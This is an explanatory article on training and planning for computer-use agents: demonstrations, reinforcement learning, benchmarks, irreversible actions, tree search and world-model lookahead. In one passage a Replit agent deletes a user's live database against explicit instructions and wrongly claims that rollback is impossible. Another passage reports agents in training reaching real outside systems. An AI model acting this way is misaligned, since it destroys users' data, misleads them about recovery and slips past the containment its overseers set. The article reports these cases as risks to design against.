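# How computer-use agents can learn and plan without trial and error on real software

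## What is a computer-use agent, and how does it learn?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A user types an instruction such as "submit my travel expenses", and the agent works through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus, buttons and fields that a person would use for the same job. Most of these agents build on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Much of their appeal is that they can automate software that has no programming interface and so can only be automated through the screen. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true of a great deal of older software in finance, healthcare and industry.

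To be useful, such an agent has to learn what software does when someone clicks on it. Practising on real software is slow, and some mistakes can't be undone, so researchers have looked for substitutes: models that predict what an action will do, planning with those predictions, and simulated software to practise in. Each substitute makes up for something that imitation and reinforcement learning, the two usual training methods, either leave out or make difficult.

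### One small task, step by step

A computer-use agent might be given a Word document that contains the line "Hello World" and told to make that line bold and save the file. The agent receives a screenshot. Its model writes a sentence or two of reasoning (Word formats whatever the user has selected, so the line must be selected first) and then an action in a fixed format, in this case a drag from just before the "H" to just after the "d". A small program turns that text into mouse events. The next screenshot shows the line highlighted, and the agent presses Ctrl+B. The text turns bold, and the agent presses Ctrl+S. After one more screenshot, it issues a special action that ends the attempt and declares success. A checker then opens the saved file and looks for the bold formatting.

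The cycle of observing, reasoning and acting is the same for long tasks, and the agent chooses from a small set of actions. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve kinds, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations, waiting and ending the task.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| sₜ | State at step t: everything about the software that determines what happens next, visible or not | The document in memory, the file on disk, the clipboard, the undo list |
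| oₜ | Observation: what the agent receives of the state | A screenshot |
| aₜ | Action | The drag, Ctrl+B, Ctrl+S |
| hₜ | History: o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ | All screenshots and actions so far |
| π(aₜ ∣ hₜ) | Policy: the part of the agent that chooses the next action, as a probability for each action given the history | The vision-language model |
| rₜ | Reward | 0 at every step but the last, then 1 if the checker finds bold text in the saved file |
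| τ | Trajectory: the recorded observations and actions of one attempt | Four screenshots and four actions |

The software determines the remaining part, a transition rule P(sₜ₊₁ ∣ sₜ, aₜ) that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Hu and colleagues treat this rule as partly random because network delays and late screen updates can make the same click lead to different states.

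The whole set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that different states can produce the same screenshot. Just after the agent presses Ctrl+B, for example, the page can look the same whether or not the file on disk has changed. The policy therefore takes the history as its input. If the history includes Ctrl+S, the agent has reason to think that the file is saved. The history can still be incomplete, because it doesn't show what somebody copied to the clipboard before the agent started, and in practice designers truncate it. Wang and colleagues' models receive three screenshots by default, with earlier steps reduced to text. Many papers write s for the screenshot itself, which is convenient but hides the difference between the screenshot and the state.

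### Learning from recordings, and learning from attempts

In imitation learning, the training data are demonstrations. At each recorded step, the model receives the instruction and the history, and training raises the probability it assigns to the demonstrator's action. The software used in the demonstrations doesn't need to be running, or even installed, during training.

The recordings can come from people. Wang and colleagues gave annotators a tool that ran in the background on their own computers and captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the operating system's list of interface elements. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. A raw recording contains thousands of small events, so a set of rules merges them into whole actions and pairs each mouse click with the last distinct frame from before the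 pointer began to move. A frame from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the correct button, revealing to the model where to click.

Agents can also make the recordings. For *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected real questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint from search logs, forums and help pages, turned them into concrete tasks, and had an agent attempt them in a sandbox. The agent first used GPT-4o, then retried the failed tasks with the stronger GPT-4.1, and completed 26.09% of the tasks in total. GPT-4.1 also judged whether each attempt succeeded. It agreed with human annotators on 86% of 100 sampled trajectories, so the set judged successful probably contains some failures. That set supplies 13,750 training trajectories, averaging 7.66 steps each.

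Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act and strengthening the behaviour that earns reward. Formally it looks for the policy that maximises the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One common algorithm, GRPO, runs several attempts at the same task and makes the actions of an attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. With a reward that arrives only at the end, this is a blunt instrument. Hu and colleagues put typical attempts at 50 to 200 steps, all of which share one success or failure, and if every attempt in the group fails there is no difference to learn from. So the method needs many attempts, and each has to run somewhere. (Offline variants reuse logged attempts, which moves the trial and error to an earlier date.)

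Developers often train agents by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs both methods in the same software and reports that each improves models with openly available weights.

### What a good demonstration leaves out

Suppose the drag in the Word example starts one line too low and highlights the date. A recording by a competent person contains no such screen. In the recordings, Ctrl+B follows a drag, so an agent that has only copied them may well press Ctrl+B. The date is then bold, the title is still unformatted, and the screen is even less like anything in the agent's training data.

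Suppose an agent chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step of a task of T steps. If every mistake stayed isolated, it would make about Tε of them. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the agent to a state that the demonstrations don't cover, and every later step is wrong too. The total then grows with T²ε, a result that Hu and colleagues take from 2011 work by Ross and colleagues. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the agent would take 0.2 wrong steps per attempt if mistakes stayed isolated and about 2 in the worst case. Results on real software are usually better than the worst case because many mistakes are easy to undo, but only if the agent notices the mistake and has learned how to respond.

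Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. A model trained on about 27,000 trajectories, given only as pairs of screenshot and action, succeeded on just 4.4% of tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. They argue that earlier datasets limited a model's ability to detect and recover from errors by accepting only flawless demonstrations, so they kept annotators' mistakes in their own. A second model compares the screenshots before and after each action and flags incorrect actions. Training skips the flagged actions, but the written reasoning for later steps can refer back to the mistake and correct it. With this reasoning added, a Qwen2-VL model trained on a similar amount of data reached 18.5%. The added text also contains plans and memory notes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to error recovery.

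Wang and colleagues found that doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps helped little, partly because agents still failed to recognise their own mistakes and wasted the extra steps in loops. In another test, they ran one model repeatedly on the same tasks with its sampling randomness switched off. It solved 20.1% of the tasks in a single run and 38.6% at least once in sixteen runs. Differences as small as the system date were enough to change the actions it took.

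The missing experience exists in the discarded data. Mu and colleagues kept 62,170 failed runs out of the training set, and these runs contain roughly nine-tenths of all the steps they recorded. The runs are useless as examples to copy, since an agent that imitated them would learn their errors, but they may be very valuable as a record of what wrong clicks do.

Using such a record calls for a different kind of learner. Imitation and reinforcement learning as described so far are model-free: the policy maps history directly to an action, and anything it has learned about consequences stays implicit. Model-based learning adds a world model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and a proposed action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the world model, which predicts what an action leads to, from the agent, which chooses actions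 for a goal. Model-based learning is much older than computer-use agents. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) trained a controller for a video game inside a learned simulation of that game. The Dreamer systems of Hafner and colleagues improve their policy on sequences of steps predicted by a world model, in settings from simulated robots to Minecraft. MuZero, by Schrittwieser and colleagues (2020), learned to plan in board games and Atari games without receiving the rules. All three predict in a compressed internal code. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, consider such codes a poor fit for software because they do not correspond to recognisable parts of an interface.

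### How benchmarks set and check tasks

OSWorld, released in April 2024 (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025), gives the agent a real desktop in a virtual machine. Each of its 369 tasks has a configuration file that sets up the machine and a script that determines whether the agent passed or failed, for instance by fetching a file the agent should have changed. At launch, people completed over 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24% (XLANG Lab, *OSWorld* page). XLANG Lab later checked every task, fixed those with outdated software, faulty scripts or ambiguous instructions, and released the revised benchmark as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

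WebArena (2023) applies the same principle to the browser. It hosts working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository, and grades the agent by either comparing its answer with a reference or checking what has changed on the site. AndroidWorld (2024) runs phone apps in an emulator, fills in each task template with new details so that an agent cannot memorise the answer, and checks the device's state to determine whether the agent succeeded. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), specialised agents have already saturated AndroidWorld's simpler, single-app tasks.

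Something similar has happened with OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists the top system at 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Both scores are well above the human score from 2024, though that score was measured on the tasks before they were repaired.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), released in June by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, is much harder than the original. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amounts in e-mailed receipts and bank records, find an employee number in an old report, and respond to a message that arrives halfway through. The e-mail service, the bank and 29 other sites are self-hosted copies with a controlled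 starting state. In some tasks, a simulated user answers questions if the agent asks.

Each task is scored on an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which are applied to the final state so that any valid route counts. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model's judgments account for 11.53% of the total score. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied. An expense claim with the right amounts but the wrong account code would therefore get most of the partial score but count as a failure in binary accuracy.

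### Scores in late 2026

The table lists the two numbers separately. The November 2026 entries come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard maintained by Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark. The developers' own claims come from the tracker Steel.dev.

| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0*, June |
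| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading, via Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | none listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks, via Steel.dev |

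These rows do not form a clean ranking. The leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at the same maximum effort, 13 percentage points apart, with no explanation for the gap. The higher score, 44.33%, cannot come from a single run over all 108 tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 108 gives that percentage. A new release in August also changed the tasks and the grading. A cautious reading is that the best agents now finish between 30% and 45% of these workflows, compared with about a fifth in June.

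The scores also measure more than how well an agent uses a graphical interface (GUI). The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) is also allowed to run shell commands on the same machine. Even in Yuan and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces and direct file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these and the GUI.

Yuan and colleagues found that the June models dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, and guessed when they should have asked. They seldom failed by clicking in the wrong place. They did worst on tasks that depended on hidden state, the part of the state that the current observation does not show. None of the plotted models completed any task of more than 163 minutes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. This looks like a result of training on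 clean demonstrations, but the developers of the leading models do not publish how they train them, so the cause remains a guess. Newer agents may do better on this point, but in *OS-Omni* (2026), a November benchmark that covers six platforms from Windows to iOS, they are still weakest on long tasks that require keeping track of state.

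## Why not let the agent practise on real software?

An agent trained only on good demonstrations learns little about what a wrong click does. It could learn this by making wrong clicks and observing the results, and for some software this is now a practical way to train. But real software poses several problems that need different solutions. For example, running more machines can make up for slow steps, but it can't unsend an email.

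### Irreversible actions and the limits of undo

An irreversible action is one the agent can't undo from within the software, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense. If an agent drafting a reply to a supplier clicks Send instead of Save, no command on the user's computer can reliably recall the message once it has reached the supplier's mail server. A mistaken purchase is easier to reverse because the shop may accept a cancellation, but somebody has to request it and perhaps pay a fee. An overwritten file can be worse because the mistake is easy to miss. If the agent saves this year's budget under last year's file name, the old figures are lost unless a backup exists, yet the spreadsheet on the screen looks normal.

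*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates temporary state, such as the scroll position or an open tab, from persistent state, such as data on a server. It calls any action that changes persistent state destructive, including reversible ones such as creating a file that the agent could then delete. The paper draws this distinction for websites, but it also applies to desktop software. Unsaved edits in a Word document fall between the two categories, because they survive scrolling and switching windows but are lost if the agent closes the document without saving.

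Undo removes some of the danger, but Guan and colleagues point out that it is limited and depends on context. Excel can restore a deleted row, but its desktop versions have long been unable to restore a deleted worksheet. Word undoes edits in reverse order, so an agent that notices a mistake nine edits later has to undo those nine good edits too. Ctrl+Z acts on whichever window is active, so if that is the Windows file manager, it reverses the last file operation instead of the last edit to the document. To use undo safely, the agent has to know what the next undo will reverse, and a screenshot often doesn't show that.

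### Hidden rewards and private data

Trial and error needs a reward, but nobody has written programs to check whether tasks in everyday software succeeded. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, point out that the evidence is often in an application's database, where screenshots don't show it. The usual substitute is a vision-language model that judges the screenshots. In purpose-built copies of phone apps, where a program could read the true state, such a judge passed 63.76% of one agent's attempts, while the program passed only 38.93%. In one taxi booking, the judge missed that the agent had picked the wrong intermediate stops. On a desktop, exporting a report to the wrong folder can end on much the same screen as exporting it to the right one, so training on such a judge's verdicts would strengthen both behaviours.

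Practice on a user's own computer also exposes whatever is on the screen. A training system stores the screenshots from each attempt and may send them to a judge model run by another company. An agent that practised filing invoices in a real accounts department would copy bank details into its training data, and it might also alter the invoices. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed the practice tasks in *ComputerRL* to avoid sensitive personal data, which is much harder to do in somebody's mailbox than with invented office documents.

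### Predictable software can still be expensive to explore

Desktop software is largely deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state has the same result. Even so, an agent can't explore it as easily as a chess program explores a game. The chess program already has the rules and can copy the board in memory as often as needed. An agent that doesn't know what a button does has to press it to find out, and then get back to the state it started from to compare that button with another one.

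The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. With five plausible actions at each step, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five steps. If the agent starts afresh for each sequence, it has to execute 15,625 actions. Cao and colleagues measured an average of 4.81 seconds per interaction on live phone apps. At that speed, the exploration would take almost 21 hours, not counting restarts, and would cover only five steps of one task. Deterministic software would give the same results on a second exploration, which helps with checking the work but doesn't shorten it.

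### How long would practice take?

Cao and colleagues put the amount of experience that effective reinforcement learning needs at 10⁶ to 10⁷ steps. If N is the number of steps, s the seconds per step and M the number of machines, the time is

T = N × s / M.

With their 4.81 seconds per step, this gives:

| Machines running in parallel | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,336 hours (56 days) | 13,361 hours (about 18 months) |
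| 100 | 13 hours | 134 hours (5.6 days) |
| 1,000 | 1.3 hours | 13 hours |

So the wait is prohibitive on one machine but quite tolerable on a thousand. Running a thousand machines for one hour still costs about as much as running one for a thousand hours. Cao and colleagues price a rented cloud phone at $0.17 a minute, or roughly $24,000 a day for a hundred phones. At that rate, ten million steps would cost about $136,000. Virtual desktops on a laboratory's own servers are probably much cheaper, so this figure isn't an estimate for desktop training.

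The calculation leaves out the time the agent's model needs to choose each action. An attempt on the live phone apps took 13.6 minutes on average. When Cao and colleagues used software that responded more than ten times faster, an attempt still took about six minutes. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) gives 4.0 seconds per round of interaction with its agent. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision cut this to 2.5 seconds, but success on OSWorld fell from 47.5% to 44.4%. Faster software therefore solves only part of the problem. Still, Hu and colleagues regard slow interfaces as one of the main reasons for the growing interest in world models.

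### Practice in virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, with its own operating system and disk, that runs as a program on a larger one. Its operator can save a complete copy, called a snapshot, start hundreds of machines from it, and throw each one away after use. If the agent deletes a folder, the next machine started from the snapshot will still have it. Two projects from 2025 show that large-scale trial and error can be practical for software that keeps everything on the local machine, although Guan and colleagues call it impractical for desktop software.

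Lai and colleagues built a cluster that can run several thousand Ubuntu desktops at once. OSWorld's original machines froze under heavy load and lost their network addresses, so the team packed them into lighter containers and spread them over many servers. One set of processors collected attempts while another updated the model, so neither had to wait for the other.

The team first trained the agent to imitate about 180,000 steps from successful attempts by other models. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks for which annotators had supplied checkers. Each correctly formatted action in a successful attempt received a reward of 1, and all other actions received 0. After 180 updates, the agent had stopped improving and its choices had become less varied. The team then trained it to imitate about 130,000 steps from its own earlier successes, which restored some variety, and ran reinforcement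 learning for another 180 updates.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of the scale. Each update used a batch of 32, with 16 attempts per task and at most 30 actions per attempt. If the 32 refers to tasks, the agent executed at most 360 × 32 × 16 × 30 ≈ 5.5 million actions over the 360 updates, which is within Cao and colleagues' range. The system could run 1,024 attempts at once, so at 4.81 seconds an action, the desktops would have needed only about seven hours to execute every action, plus the model's computing time.

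In a test of each training stage with the language model Qwen2.5-14B, success on OSWorld rose from 31.9% after imitation to 42.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning and 45.8% after the second. The team's best agent, built on a different model, reached 48.9%. This was a leading result in August 2025, though the best systems now score far higher. The agents could also call 103 ready-made functions for particular applications. Giving such functions to GPT-4o, with no further training, raised its success from 11.2% to 26.2%. The final score is therefore a weaker measure of skill with a mouse than it seems, and the comparison between training stages is better evidence that practice helps.

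UI-TARS-2 also used several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. Most of the interface tasks in this stage took place in a browser, where the agent looked up information or operated one of 690 websites. The improvement on OSWorld therefore shows that skills learned in the browser transferred to the desktop, and is not really a test of practice on desktop software. For browser games, the team could replace the browser's timing functions to make the game run faster, which is not possible on a remote server that belongs to someone else.

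UI-TARS-2 also shows that practice can work with an unreliable reward. For general tasks on websites, a version of the model judged its own attempts from the written history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, it achieved an F1 score of 83.8, which combines the share of its "success" verdicts that were right with the share of real successes it found. It passed many failed attempts as successes. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that training still worked because a failed attempt usually contains plenty of correct steps, and rewarding those helps more than rewarding the wrong steps hurts. The higher scores on benchmarks with independent checkers support this for ordinary tasks. They are little evidence about rare, serious mistakes in otherwise correct attempts, which such a judge would reward.

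### What a reset cannot restore

A snapshot contains only the virtual machine's own disk and memory. If the agent sends an email and the operator then restores the snapshot, the message disappears from the Sent folder, but the recipient still has it. Likewise, an order stays in the shop's database, and an online account locked after too many wrong passwords stays locked. Restoring the snapshot also wipes the local record of what the agent did, which makes things slightly worse. Even after a harmless session, the restored machine may hold an old login that the server no longer accepts.

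The choice of training tasks reflects this limit. Lai and colleagues' guidelines required every task to operate on files inside one working folder. The UI-TARS-2 team removed websites that required a login when building its general web tasks. Cao and colleagues say logins and remote servers are among the main reasons training on live apps is unstable and expensive. They did train one agent on live WeChat mini-apps, small services inside the Chinese messaging app, and it went from completing 55 of 149 test tasks to 61. So practice on live services is possible, but most of the evidence for large-scale practice comes from tasks with few outside consequences, such as editing a spreadsheet.

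Developers can host their own copies of the outside services, as OSWorld 2.0 does for a bank and an email system. They can also cut the virtual machine off from the internet, but then the agent can't practise any task that needs it. Developers also have to make sure the machine stays cut off. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents under test or in training had reached real outside systems.

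### Trying several actions before choosing one

An agent can also use trial and error during a task, without any training. In tree search, it tries several actions from the same state and continues from the most promising result. Koh, McAleer and colleagues actually executed the actions on self-hosted copies of websites in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024).

To judge how promising a state is, the researchers show GPT-4o the task and the screenshots so far and ask whether the agent has succeeded, has failed, or hasn't succeeded yet but is on the right track. These answers count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and the state's score is the average of 20 answers. The language model then proposes up to five actions, and the search adds the resulting states to a list and next visits the one with the highest priority. To save time, the search gives each new state the score of the state before it until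 it visits the new one. The search stops when a score is high enough or when it has explored 20 states, and the agent then goes to the best state found.

All this depends on backtracking, or returning to an earlier state. Suppose a Word document contains tracked changes and the agent wants to compare Accept All with Reject All. Accept All leaves nothing to reject, so the agent must restore the document before it tries Reject All. On a website, Koh and colleagues point out that the Back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. Their system instead resets the whole environment and repeats every action that led to the state it wants.

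With GPT-4o, search raised success from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark in which tasks depend on images. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, success rose with the search budget, from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with five states and 37.0% with 20. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's scores with the benchmark's true reward, success reached 43.5%, so better scoring would have helped too. These results come from websites and a 2024 model. Today's agents make fewer mistakes, so search may have less to correct.

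Search of this kind can require up to 20 times as many calls to the language model. It also requires that the agent be able to undo every action it tries. If the agent tests Place Order by clicking it, it places a real order. Koh and colleagues say that in real use the search would have to avoid actions that can't be undone, and they suggest either a classifier that recognises them or a world model in which the agent could search without touching the real site.

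Search can even lower an agent's success rate if backtracking is crude. Dihan and colleagues tested this on 155 WebArena tasks with an agent that already compared several actions at each step. Adding plain tree search lowered its success rate from 54.84% to 51.61%, a loss of five tasks. WebOperator, their improved version, reached 60.00%. To return to an earlier page, it opens the nearest earlier web address that reloads reliably, then repeats only the clicks and entries made after that point. It does this in a second browser tab and compares the page with a stored copy before each action. If the two differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged.

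Better backtracking contributed less to these results than the total suggests. Recognising destructive actions and jumping to saved addresses brought no overall gain by themselves. The large improvement, to 58.71%, came when the team added rules for choosing what to try, such as trying safe actions before destructive ones. With the second tab, the agent then solved two more tasks. Most desktop programs also have no equivalent of a web address that restores a particular state, so a desktop version would probably need snapshots of the virtual machine.

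### Making real actions safer

Another approach is to prepare a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. GoEX, a 2024 research prototype by Shishir Patil and colleagues, pairs an action with an operation that reverses it, if one exists, so a person can look at the result and decide whether to keep it. If none exists, the system restricts what the agent can access so that a mistake does less damage. Desktop software could similarly copy a file before each edit or hold an outgoing email for a few minutes. The delay gives the user time to notice a mistake, but they can't undo the email once it has been sent.

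Being able to undo a change also helps only if somebody knows it's possible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. According to the agent's messages, a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. This was a coding agent, which doesn't operate software through the screen, but a computer-use agent could just as easily be wrong about what it can undo.

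The user can instead approve risky actions in advance, if something identifies them. Before an action, WebOperator flags button clicks and presses of the Enter key, unless a label such as "search" or "back" suggests that the action is harmless. Afterwards, it inspects the browser's network traffic and counts the action as destructive if it sent requests that typically change or delete data, rather than only fetch it. After a destructive action, WebOperator no longer tries to return to earlier states and starts a new search from the current one. This second check can't prevent harm, because it happens after the action and WebOperator doesn't reverse the change.

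Only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive. If a user had to approve every flagged action, nearly two out of three interruptions would be unnecessary, and the user may soon start clicking Allow without reading the requests. Approval is even less practical during training. If just 1% of 5.5 million practice steps needed approval, people would have to review 55,000 steps.

The 37% figure doesn't measure how often agents cause damage, because many destructive actions are what the user asked for. Ordinary success rates don't measure it either, because an attempt that fails without changing anything counts the same as one that fails after deleting the wrong folder. Lai and colleagues sorted their agent's failures by cause, such as misreading the screen or losing track across several applications, but not by whether they left lasting damage. A useful measurement would count unwanted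 changes separately, including those in attempts that otherwise succeeded.

Better warnings would require an estimate of what an action will do. Dihan and colleagues describe WebGuard, a classifier that learns to rate the risk of web actions directly, and InferAct, a system that uses a second language model to simulate an action's effect and warns the user before a risky action. They also suggest that a learned world model could make WebOperator's warnings more precise, though each prediction would take more computing time.

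## How does an agent look ahead before it acts?

A model that predicts what an action will do can also help an agent choose between actions. In lookahead planning, the agent considers several possible next actions, predicts where each would lead, and executes only the one with the best predicted result. If the predictions are good enough, the agent can evaluate clicking Place Order without ordering anything, whereas tree search by real execution would have to click the button to see the result.

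### The procedure

At each step of a task:

1. The agent observes the screen.
2. Its policy proposes m candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, the world model imagines the next k steps. The imagined sequence is a simulated rollout, and k is its horizon.
4. A scorer, usually a language model, rates how well each rollout serves the user's task.
5. The agent executes the first action of the best-rated rollout on the real software.
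6. It observes the real result, discards the imagined ones and starts again.

With a horizon of three, the agent imagines three steps but executes only the first, using the other two to help judge it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relates this to model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller simulates several courses of action, carries out the start of the best one, and plans again from new measurements. Each round starts from a real observation, so the agent may be able to correct a mistake caused by a bad prediction, unless the mistake was an irreversible action.

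In the formulas below, hₜ is again the history of observations and actions so far, and ~ means that the left side is a random sample from the distribution on the right.

Rollout: ôⱼ(i) ~ W( · ∣ ĥⱼ(i − 1), aⱼ(i − 1) ), for i = 1, …, k

Score: vⱼ = (1/n) Σ V(g, hₜ, τ̂ⱼ)

Choice: aₜ = aⱼ(0), for the j with the largest vⱼ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | The user's instruction |
| aⱼ(0) | Candidate j, one of the m actions that the policy proposes |
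| W | The world model, which gives a probability for each possible next observation |
| ôⱼ(i) | The observation that W predicts i steps after the present; the hat marks it as imagined |
| ĥⱼ(i) | The real history plus the first i imagined steps, so ĥⱼ(0) = hₜ |
| aⱼ(i), for i from 1 to k − 1 | An imagined follow-up action, which the policy chooses from ĥⱼ(i) |
| τ̂ⱼ | The whole rollout: aⱼ(0), ôⱼ(1), aⱼ(1), …, ôⱼ(k) |
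| V | The scorer, which turns a rollout into a number |
| n | The number of rollouts for each candidate; the sum runs over them |
| vⱼ | The score of candidate j |

The average matters when the world model is uncertain. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of a bad result, a single rollout won't show it 90% of the time, and ten rollouts won't show it about 35% of the time. With enough rollouts, vⱼ approaches the expected value, the sum of each outcome's probability times its value.

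When k is 1, there are no follow-up actions, so the world model only has to predict one step. Chu and colleagues call a model that can do this a "predictor". They reserve "simulator" for a model that can predict many steps in a row without breaking the rules of the software.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to make this year's budget from last year's and keep both. The agent has opened a workbook in Excel and typed in the new figures. The window is too narrow to show the full file name, so the agent can't tell whether it is editing the original or a copy. Its policy proposes pressing Ctrl+S, pressing F12 to open the Save As window, or clicking the File tab to find Save As.

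The agent looks one step ahead. The scorer gives each imagined outcome a value between 0 and 1 for the chance that the task will end well from there. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Imagined outcomes and their values | Score if the model expects the overwrite | Score if it mostly misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+S | Replaces last year's file (0) or saves a separate copy (1) | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
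| F12 | Save As opens (0.8) or nothing happens because another window is active (0.5) | 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Click File | The File menu opens (0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first case, the world model estimates that the workbook is probably the original and gives the overwrite a probability of 0.9. The agent therefore chooses F12, which opens the Save As window, where it can type a new name. In the second case, the world model has learned from recordings in which Ctrl+S nearly always did what the user wanted, so it gives the overwrite a probability of only 0.1. The agent chooses Ctrl+S and may well overwrite last year's budget.

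If p is the predicted probability of the overwrite, Ctrl+S scores 1 − p, so it wins whenever p is below 0.215. The world model's estimate of p doesn't need to be very accurate here, but it must be above 0.215 for the agent to reject Ctrl+S when there is a real danger of overwriting.

The bad choice is partly due to the scale, which measures only the chance that the task will end well, so losing the file counts no worse than failing the task without doing any damage. If losing the file counts as −5, Ctrl+S scores 1 − 6p. At p = 0.1 that is 0.4, and F12 again has the higher score. A penalty like this can make up for a world model that underestimates a danger, but it has no effect if the model gives the danger a probability of zero.

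### The first web agents with world models

Lookahead planning reached web agents in late 2024. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether language models could already predict what an action does to a web page. They gave four leading models a page, an action and two possible next pages. The models picked the right page 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would score 50%. In a second test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct action from ten. It succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the result of each action. Seeing the results helped GPT-4o choose, but the first test showed that the models were poor at predicting those results themselves.

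The team therefore trained a world model. An agent attempted 870 invented tasks on WebArena's sites and produced about 14,000 examples, each containing a page, an action and the page that followed. Most of a page stays the same after a click, and the text version of a page averaged about 4,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. So a program matched the elements of the two pages and listed those that had appeared, disappeared or changed, and a language model turned the list into a short description. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, then learned to predict this description from the task, the page and the action.

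When the agent runs, it samples 20 actions from its policy, keeps the three most frequent, and predicts the page that would follow each. A second Llama model then scores each option. It was trained on recorded trajectories in which, for example, the third action of ten has a value of 0.3. The score therefore estimates how far the agent has got through the whole task, even though the agent looks only one step ahead.

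A month later, Gu and colleagues published WebDreamer, whose basic version needs no training. GPT-4o proposes actions, drops the clearly irrelevant ones, and describes in words what each remaining action would change on the page. It then uses a separate prompt to score the imagined steps as 1, 0.5 or 0, the same scale Koh and colleagues used for real pages. WebDreamer averages these scores over several rollouts. The scoring prompt tells the model that the predictions may be wrong and that an unreasonable one probably means failure.

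The table gives the share of tasks completed. The agents in the first and third to fifth rows used GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Without lookahead | With lookahead | Real tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (Chae and colleagues) | 12.8% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| WebArena, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 13.5% | not tested |
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks (Gu and colleagues) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
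| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on live sites | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on live sites | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |

Lookahead helped on every benchmark, though on Mind2Web-Live the difference was only five tasks. Real tree search did better wherever the researchers could run it, which makes sense because it scores real results. It gained 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for Chae and colleagues' agent. Chae and colleagues emphasise the relative gains, which were 29.7% for their agent and 28.0% for tree search, but their agent's was larger only because it started from a lower score.

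The main advantage over tree search was speed. Chae and colleagues' agent took 140 seconds per task, compared with 748 for tree search. On the three VisualWebArena sites, WebDreamer averaged 179 to 234 seconds, compared with 749 to 972 for tree search and 68 to 88 for an agent without lookahead. WebDreamer executed about as many real actions as the agent without lookahead, while tree search executed nearly three times as many. WebDreamer could also run on live sites, which researchers can't reset.

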